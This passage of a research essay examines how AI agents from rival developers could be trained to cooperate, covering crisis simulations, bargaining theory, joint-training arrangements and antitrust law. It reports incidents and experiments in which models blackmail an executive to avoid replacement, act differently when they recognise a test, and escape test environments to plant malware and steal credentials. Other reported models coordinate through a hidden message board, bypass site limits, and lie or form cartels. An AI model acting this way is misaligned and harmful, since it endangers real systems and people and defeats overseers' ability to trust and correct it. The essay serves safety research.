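A developer could add a penalty for false claims, which a program can easily detect by comparing each claim with the private instructions. Threats, hints and vague promises are usually judged by another language model, which can be wrong. In a 2024 study using Sotopia, a set of simulated social tasks, a model used as a judge rated agents trained for those tasks higher than human judges did. The score should therefore also include things a program can count, such as missed deals, broken promises, leaked secrets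 and payments beyond the agent's authority.

### What models learn from playing each other

The 2025 paper *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found much the same problem in practice. The researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models in social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. The models started out fairly cooperative, but standard training made them opportunistic. This opportunism carried over to agents they had not trained with, and they could exploit more advanced commercial models.

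The researchers then switched to a training rule called Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more likely to benefit its partner if earlier dealings have gone well for the agent, and less likely if they have gone badly. Agents trained this way earned more together and still resisted greedy partners. This is encouraging evidence that training can teach agents to cooperate without being gullible, though the games were small and had clear payoffs.

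Other studies have tested whether skills learned in games carry over to other tasks. SPIRAL, published in 2025, trained a small language model by self-play in a simple form of poker and reported gains of 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning. MARS, published the same year, trained a model of similar size in cooperative and competitive games and improved its results in games left out of the training by up to 28.7%. These results show that self-play can improve general reasoning and strategy, but they are weak evidence about crises, because the new games also had fixed rules and a score that both sides understood.

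The board game Diplomacy is a better test of dealing with strangers, because seven players make and break alliances. In 2021, Meta's researchers trained an agent purely by self-play on the version without communication, and its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human games. Their next system, Cicero, combined a language model trained on human conversations with a planner that stayed close to human play, the same anchoring idea that SPACeR later applied to driving. This approach worked with partners Cicero had never played with, and in 40 online games with people in 2022, it scored more than twice the average. But Cicero learned from a large archive of Diplomacy games, and no such archive exists for crises between companies' AI systems.

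The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested how well agents cooperate with strangers. It used Concordia, a text simulator from Google DeepMind in which one language model acts as a game master and describes the consequences of the characters' actions. Entrants designed the memory and instructions around a language model but did not fine-tune it, so the contest measured agent design more than training. The scenarios included haggling, a labour dispute and friends choosing a pub, and the final tests used unfamiliar situations and characters. The organisers found large gaps between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation requires, especially when an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm, both of which a crisis may well require.

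Familiar games can also give a misleading picture of cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that the classic games are probably in models' training data, and that irrelevant changes in wording can alter how models play. It proposes measuring separate properties across many different tasks, such as whether an agent keeps a promise even when doing so leaves it worse off. Researchers would then use whole simulated encounters to check whether those properties predict the outcome. This is a sensible way to use simulation when nobody can observe the real encounter, although it fails if the list leaves out an important property.

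Training a model to deal with one kind of counterpart has already made it behave worse towards another. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic introduced training to help its Claude models resist hostile agents. Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, where models run competing simulated businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training specific to business tasks. When it left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence of the cause, but because both were removed together, it doesn't show which contributed more.

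Cooperative training carries the opposite risk. Developers train models to work as subagents, which take tasks from a coordinating agent. OpenAI believes such training helped make its agents defer to other agents in a cyberattack in 2026. Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that rewarding agents for their individual share of a team's result could teach them to exaggerate their contribution or hide their work to stop others from claiming credit for it. This is another form of the seesaw problem from driving, so developers need to test each change with partners, rivals and strangers.

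An agent that does well with strangers may not keep doing well. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an agent that aggressively exploits a pattern in others' behaviour gives them a reason to change it. A buyer that has learned to claim $60,000 will do well until sellers notice that it always makes this claim and stop believing it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the counterparts adapt to the agent.

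### How untrained models behave in simulated crises

Simulated international crises show how models behave without special preparation. An early study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had language models run invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

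Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. The 21 games covered seven scenarios, including a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table gives how often each model went at least as far as each level:

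| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never used the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When they backed down, they only reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

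GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended scenarios and in all of its appearances in scenarios with a deadline. In one game, it acted with restraint for 18 turns. Gemini noted this pattern and expected a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. A counterpart model fitted to the first 18 turns would have failed to predict that attack. Similarly, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have underestimated how often it uses nuclear weapons when there is one.

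The exact rates deserve less weight than these patterns. Each model played 12 games against rivals and one against itself, for a total of 14 appearances, so one appearance changes a rate by 7 percentage points. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Some of the behaviour came from the instructions, which described one of the leaders as unpredictable. To represent accidents, the simulator sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, never a milder one. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, so it never deliberately chose one.

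Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which is compatible with the table if one side's use is enough to count a game. They object to treating such games as evidence about human leaders, but this objection doesn't apply to studying how the models themselves behave. They also suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about backing down or accepting defeat. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests training models on crises where a concession is the best move. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes follow-up research with more concrete scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, because the abstract ones offer limited insight into real escalation.

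A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. The combined rate averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of this gap may reflect the countries' actual policies.

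This doesn't refute Payne's results, because the models answered one multiple-choice question at a time, with no opponent reacting to their choices, and only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The results may differ because escalation builds up over repeated moves, which single questions can't capture, or because Payne's scenarios encouraged it. Running the same models through the same crises in both formats would help distinguish these explanations.

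Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Developers therefore need many runs and several wordings of a crisis to tell whether training has changed a model's behaviour.

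The fixed options were also a problem. In a smaller check, the researchers let the models reject all the options and propose their own. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real negotiations often succeed through such conditional offers, but an agent trained in an environment that allows only "cooperate" and "refuse" would get no practice at making them.

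### When a model recognises the test

A driving agent may exploit a flaw in its simulator, but a language model can also read the scenario, conclude that it is a test and behave accordingly. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its rate of harmful behaviour when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

ra + (1 − r)b.

Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of the encounters it recognises as tests and 20% of those it takes to be real, and it recognises nine tests in ten. The harm rate measured in testing is 2.9%, but the model would cause harm in 20% of real encounters if it took them to be real. If a newer version recognises 99 tests in 100 but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The developer would see an improvement even though the model was just as dangerous in use.

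Training has the same weakness. If the model recognises most of the simulated crises as tests, it earns most of its reward for behaving well in what it has identified as tests. The good behaviour may generalise to real crises, or the model may learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that models can behave very differently when they believe a situation is real than when they believe it is a test. Anthropic gave models the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, addressed this problem by editing a model's written reasoning. Removing its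 remarks about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, which is stronger evidence that recognising a test affects what the model does.

The problem persists in newer models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios designed to tempt a model to break out of a weak test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better recognition of tests could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had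 a similar rate, 3.3%.

To measure r, developers can run the same encounter several times, changing only the clues about whether it is real, and compare what the model does. Counting suspicious remarks isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### When a model takes reality for a test

The opposite error has already caused harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password stolen from one of them to enter a security company's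 database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had sincerely mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. It revised that conclusion in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, in a report that also disclosed a fourth incident. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever would let it continue the task.

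Another model in these incidents, an internal research version, eventually identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck, although it looked like a hopeful sign in July.

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The later models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell whether they would do the same on the real internet.

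A model can have good reason to stop even if it thinks its surroundings are probably simulated. For example, finishing the task might be worth 1, while the attack would do harm worth 1,000 if the target were real. If the model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, the expected harm is still 10, ten times the value of finishing. An environment that rewards finishing and never penalises reckless actions, on the grounds that nothing in it is real, teaches the model to ignore this calculation.

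Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Such exercises would also be useful for training, with a reward for stopping to ask. In one of the company's experiments, training a model in more environments aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on.

Models can also cause trouble on real websites without mistaking them for simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a wider set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions online. The cases described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* mostly involved getting around a restriction instead of stopping. In the case closest to a mix-up, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally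 closed it. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page. Neither model was reported to have believed the site was simulated, so being better at telling real sites from simulated ones might not have prevented these errors. Practice with pages that submit immediately, or with practice copies that break, would address them more directly.

### Encounters missing from the simulations

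Anderson reviewed three recent security incidents that each involved several agents. These incidents suggest encounters that training should include, although much about their causes is still unclear.

In the first, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used file names in a compromised software store as a hidden message board, shared ways to break in, and sometimes justified continuing by saying their peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. The missing encounter is one where an agent is stuck on a task and finds messages from other agents offering a forbidden way to complete it. Training should reward an agent that refuses and reports the messages. But the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat,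 and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test. Training on the message board alone might therefore not address the original problem.

The second incident happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also coordinated through public code repositories across test runs that were meant to be separate. A simulation of this encounter would need a human counterpart who hesitates, asks questions and says no. It would also need traces left by earlier runs, which developers normally remove by starting every episode afresh.

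In the third, a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. If nothing in a task reveals the larger plan, practice won't teach the agent to refuse it. The simulation would have to score what the copies accomplish together, and the results may be more useful for improving the monitoring system than for training the individual agent.

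Conflicting instructions are easier to simulate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out and disguised harmful code as a rival's. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In successful runs, the agents realized that the others were following different orders, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

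Nobody had fine-tuned these models for the experiment, so developers can use its results as a baseline for measuring the effects of training. But all the agents in a run were copies of one model, and copies tend to make similar choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a project. A truce that three copies of Mythos 5 reach easily may be much harder to reach with another company's model.

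Developers also need to avoid teaching agents to distrust everyone. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a decision where the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option and facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent trained only to resist its peers might ignore the one agent that has noticed the target is real. The training set therefore needs encounters where the lone dissenter is right as well as ones where the other agents are lying.

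## Training together with systems built by rivals

Suppose a fault takes two companies' systems offline, and their agents have to agree on which system restarts first. The company that goes first gains 2 and the other gains 1. If the agents don't agree, neither system restarts and both companies gain nothing:

| | Agent 2 wants company 1 first | Agent 2 wants company 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 wants company 1 first** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
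| **Agent 1 wants company 2 first** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The first developer trains its agent to give priority to whichever company reported the fault first, and the second trains its agent to give priority to the company with more customers. Neither rule favours a particular company, and copies of the same agent always agree. When the two agents meet, however, their rules may conflict. If each rule is equally likely to favour either company, independently of the other rule, the agents disagree in half of their encounters, and their combined gain falls from 3 to 1.5 on average.

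In half of the disagreements, each agent insists that its own company go first, and in the other half, each insists on letting the other company go first. Greed doesn't explain any of them, since both developers want a good outcome.

Letting the agents talk may not solve the problem. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), GPT-4o agents played a game with the same structure and coordinated worse when they could exchange messages. Newer models may use messages better, but they would still need a reason to choose one rule over the other.

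### Choosing an equilibrium and a prior

Clifton calls this the equilibrium selection problem. Both ways of restarting the systems are equilibria, and agents that meet repeatedly have many more. Almost any division that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium if the agents punish departures from it. A counterpart playing a different equilibrium may therefore mistake an agent's faithful play for a breach and punish it.

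Clifton's prior selection problem concerns what agents believe about each other before they have any evidence. Suppose one agent threatens to do 10 units of damage to another unless the target hands over 2 units. Some threateners are committed to carrying out the threat, and others are bluffing. The target should pay if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. A threatener that assumes the target puts this chance at 50% expects to be paid, so it commits. But if the target puts the chance at 10%, it expects to lose only 1 unit by refusing, so it refuses and the threatener does the damage, which harms both.

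If both had started from 50%, the target would have paid, and if both had started from 10%, the threatener would have had no reason to commit itself. Standard game theory avoids the clash by assuming that the agents share a prior, but separate developers have no reason to give their agents the same one. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a network's priors may depend on its random starting weights or on the agents it happened to train with. Averaging the beliefs that the agents report wouldn't work, because the target would gain by understating its belief. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a method for calculating the probability from evidence that both agents can observe.

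The problem could worsen as agents improve. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* argues that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people can't.

### Bargaining experiments

In 2021, Clifton and several other researchers tested whether agents that trained separately could bargain with each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, used four games. Two were dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The other two were bargaining games in which fair-minded agents can want different things. The simpler one offers two agreements, and the agents can also toss a coin between them:

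| Agreement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss (averages) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximises the total would choose the first agreement, one that protects the worse-off party would choose the second, and one that maximises the product of the two gains would choose the coin toss. There are reasonable arguments for each measure. The restart game is easier because the two companies' positions are symmetrical, so a coin toss that both agents can observe is best by every impartial measure.

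In the more complex game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They must work together to collect some coins, which benefit one agent more than the other. Each can also collect certain coins alone. Collecting only the shared coins gives the highest total, but for a more equal result, the agent that gains less must sometimes take a coin for itself.

One training method taught each agent to cooperate according to a given measure of fairness and to punish a counterpart that departed from it. The researchers then compared agents that had trained together (self-play) with agents that had trained separately (cross-play). In the two dilemmas, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they had used the same measure of fairness in training, and much worse if they had used different ones.

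The table gives the cross-play scores in the coin game. An outcome scores 1 if it is the best possible under at least one of the measures, and 0 if cooperation fails completely:

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts highest total | Second agent accepts less inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
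| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two measures clash badly in one order (0.12) and hardly at all in the other (0.92). This is probably because, in the bad order, the agent that gained less also cared about inequality, so it took coins for itself and the other agent punished it for cheating. Stastny and colleagues observed agents in this game mistaking a different idea of fairness for cheating. A developer who tested the pair in only one order could have missed the problem.

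The researchers call agents that accept either measure norm-adaptive. If one detects that its counterpart is following another acceptable measure, it picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures on that list. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69, and making the first one adaptive raised it to 0.91.

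Adaptive agents are easier to exploit, though. In the simpler game, if agent 1 is adaptive and its counterpart accepts only the second agreement, agent 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Each developer is therefore tempted to list only the measure that favours it, but if both do so, their agents get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose agent 1 holds out for the first agreement and agent 2 for the second. Agent 2's policy is part of an equilibrium in which agent 1's best reply earns 2, so agent 1 can't earn more than 2 against it. By the same argument, agent 2 can't earn more than 1. An agent that exceeds these limits against counterparts with other norms is no longer playing an equilibrium, so others can exploit it.

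These experiments show clearly that separate training can cause bargaining to fail, but they provide little evidence of how often it would. The games were small, the agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers chose the measures by hand and discarded some training runs in which the agents had learned the wrong measure.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired different language models in a game like the restart problem. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the option that favoured the player in the first seat, although the other player knew it was getting less. Models that learn from similar text may therefore share some conventions without their developers agreeing on them, though a real crisis may have no obvious first seat. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, larger models that always cooperated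 with their own copies stopped cooperating when they met the smallest model, which did not.

Even copies of the same model may not agree. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses a scale on which 0 is the equilibrium benchmark and 1 is the best joint outcome. In self-play, GPT-5.6 scored only 0.47 to 0.60 on three types of game, one of which was like the restart problem.

### What ordinary behaviour cannot reveal

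An agent might try to learn its counterpart's idea of fairness by watching it in ordinary dealings. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, explains why this can fail however much data the agent collects. Two models of the counterpart may predict exactly the same ordinary behaviour and differ only in a situation the agent hasn't observed.

Clifton's example can be put in dollars. One agent proposes how to split $100, and the counterpart accepts or gets nothing, in which case the proposer gets nothing either. The counterpart has always refused offers below $20 and accepted larger ones. There are two possible explanations:

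- It dislikes unfair offers enough to give up $15 to avoid accepting one, and expects refusing to earn it another $5 in later deals by making it look tough.
- It would give up only $5 out of dislike, and expects its tough reputation to earn it $15.

The limit is $20 under both explanations, so even a million ordinary deals would not change the agent's confidence in either. In a final deal between the two, reputation no longer matters, so the counterpart will accept anything above $15 if the first explanation is right and anything above $5 if the second is.

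The counterpart would accept $16 under either explanation, leaving the agent with $84. It would accept $6 only if the second explanation is right, leaving the agent with $94. Otherwise it would refuse, and both would get nothing. An agent that started out 90% sure of the second explanation expects $84.60 from the lower offer, so it offers $6.

Higher stakes should make the agent more careful. If a refusal also cost the agent $1,000, the safe offer would be better unless the agent were more than 99% sure of the second explanation. But higher stakes help only if the agent still considers the less likely explanation, so Clifton recommends choosing the starting beliefs carefully and making sure agents can reason about every model that fits the data.

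Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play a range of games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both looked cooperative until the tenth round, when their opponents could no longer retaliate. Gemini had cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never did in the tenth, while Claude still cooperated 57% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because each of these models played only once in each combination of game and opponent, but the difference in the last round is large.

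This is the best argument for training with rivals' systems, because a joint simulation can stage an encounter in which the explanations predict different behaviour. In Clifton's example, a single final deal with an offer of $10 would show which explanation is right. The test works only if the counterpart behaves as it would in reality, but a language model may recognise that it is in a simulation and act differently. A counterpart with a reputation to protect also has a reason to look tougher in the simulation than it is.

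### Five ways to train together

Developers who want compatible agents have several options, which differ in how much they reveal:

| Arrangement | What rivals learn | How a company could cheat | How to check | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging copies with private information masked | How the agent acts in any situation they try | Supply a milder copy than the one in use | Run the copy and the deployed agent through the same encounters | Companies must exchange new copies |
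| A simulator run by a third party | Only the results that the operator releases | Submit a different version | The operator compares the submitted files with the deployed ones | The company resubmits before release |
| Published descriptions of behaviour | What the agent is meant to do | Leave out awkward cases | Test the public version against the description | The company revises the description |
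| Agreed rules for particular encounters | Little beyond the rule | Claim that the rule doesn't apply | Compare both sides' records of the encounter | The rule stays, but the company retests the agent |
| Periodic joint fine-tuning after deployment | How the agent acts and how training changes it | Retrain the agent privately afterwards | Repeat some encounters without warning | The companies hold another session |

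When companies exchange copies of their agents for training, each can hide private information by giving its agent invented figures in every simulated encounter. The rival then learns how the agent bargains when it can pay up to $500,000, for example, but not what its real limit will be. Restricting the number of trials adds little protection. If an agent answers consistently, a rival can halve the range of possible demands with each trial, so it needs only about ten trials to find the highest of 1,000 demands that the agent will accept.

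Torges suggests "interlab" training environments or tournaments, where systems from different developers interact before release. A neutral operator could run these simulations without giving either company the other's agent. This depends on the operator keeping both companies' secrets and having access to the files the companies deploy.

**Published descriptions** of rivals' systems are cheap but can quickly go out of date. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. Some of OpenAI's drop may reflect differences in model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, but a description of one version would still have been a poor guide to the next.

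In the restart game, the companies could agree to follow a public random number. An agent that loses the draw still gains 1 by accepting the result and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to cheat in a single encounter. Torges notes that such agreements are mostly self-enforcing, although an agent that expects many encounters might hold out for a better rule later. Aircraft already use a similar arbitrary rule to choose opposite directions. Agreeing on a rule is probably the best place for AI developers to start, because it reveals so little.

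But rules only cover encounters that somebody has defined. For other cases, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes collaborative game specification, in which the agents exchange their models of the situation, combine them into one and solve it with an agreed method. This could prevent the clash of priors in the threat example. It would not help agents that had already made incompatible commitments, and the developers would still have to agree on the method.

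Joint fine-tuning was Clifton's original suggestion for rare, high-stakes encounters. Its main advantage is that both agents change together, so neither trains against a version that is about to be replaced. But two companies could settle on a convention that a third doesn't share. The method also requires many pairings. If five companies each released a new version of their agent every month, and each version had to train with the other four companies' agents, there would be 240 pairings a year.

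### Secrecy, suspicion and exploitation

Kokotajlo expected developers to guard their agents' code and distrust proposals from rivals. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for models already on sale, since a rival can query them like any other customer without obtaining the code. It is a much greater obstacle for unreleased models and agents with confidential instructions, which might also matter most in a crisis between companies.

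Suspicion is harder to remove, because a company could propose joint training to study a rival. Torges suggests starting with agreements on other matters, which build trust and establish procedures. The companies could also start with arrangements that reveal little to either side, such as the random number for restarts.

Even a company that joins in good faith may end up exploiting its rival. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so an agent that practises against a copy of its rival may learn to exploit that rival's weaknesses. Adversaries trained against the Go program KataGo showed how effective such training can be. Giving both companies equal access makes the contest fairer but doesn't reduce this risk. The simulator could reward agents for their combined result, but a company could still retrain its agent afterwards to serve itself.

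Another approach is to make failure less damaging. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk developed the idea of a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts in addition to its other goals so that others will target it with threats instead of something valuable. For example, the agent might care about keeping a harmless button from being pressed. If both sides treat a threat to press the button as they would treat a threat of serious harm, a threat that fails ends with a pressed button and no serious harm. It is difficult to convince the threatener that the agent really cares about the button, and the formal version of the idea requires the agents to be transparent to each other.

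### Whose idea of fairness

Choosing which outcomes the joint simulator rewards is itself a bargaining problem. In the game with two agreements, the first company gains most if the simulator rewards the highest total, while the second gains most if it rewards equality. Torges argues that developers can't safely leave the choice to more intelligent agents, because any method of settling the dispute also favours one side.

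Torges adds that developers may find it easier to agree now because they don't yet know which rule would benefit them. If each company in the restart game thinks it is equally likely to be favoured, any workable rule is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0 if the agents can't agree. This is a good reason to choose rules early, but it weakens once a company knows, for example, that it has the most customers.

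Without an agreement, the second developer to deploy can adapt its system to the first's. A requirement to test each new system with existing ones would encourage such adaptation, but Torges warns that it could also reward companies for rushing to deploy first so that they can set the terms. Building a single joint system would avoid bargaining between agents. Torges thinks this would probably be better for the world, but expects developers to find separate, compatible systems easier to arrange.

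### Competition law

American law restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

Joint safety training looks easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials doubt that companies need an exemption for safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Guidance from 2014 gives companies some reassurance that they can share technical information on cyber threats, as long as they don't discuss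 prices, output or strategic plans. They can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law lets rival AI companies cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more freedom to cooperate than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which concerns agreements to slow development, finds that existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. OpenAI says its current safety talks with rivals need no exemption.

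Regulators would have good reason to examine what the agents practise. Affonso cites earlier research in which reinforcement-learning agents learned to keep prices high together without being programmed to. Two sellers' agents that train to avoid conflict might also learn not to undercut each other. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping records for an outside reviewer and leaving prices out of the scenarios. Leaving prices out would be practical in scenarios about restarting systems or containing a runaway agent, but not in commercial negotiations, where price is the subject.

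### What rivals have done so far

The closest arrangement between AI developers was a pilot in summer 2025, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation and helping people cause harm, among other things. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. The pilot shows that rivals can give each other access and publish the results, but neither company used it to train its own models to deal with the other's.

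The two companies later discussed a more formal agreement, which was still incomplete in September 2026. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that it would be legally binding and cover models already on sale, and that neither company would keep the other's data from the tests. That last condition makes the deal easier to accept, but it would also rule out most joint training, since an agent can't learn from encounters that its developer isn't allowed to record. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* describes separate talks about an industry body, which might set rules for encounters between agents.

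METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a possible operator for a joint simulator and already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of its employees have broad access at Anthropic, although Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says this excludes customer data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. METR is also one of four organisations with deep access at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

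None of these arrangements trains rivals' agents together. Driving projects such as Gigaflow and TerraZero don't either, because their developers built or chose the other agents themselves.
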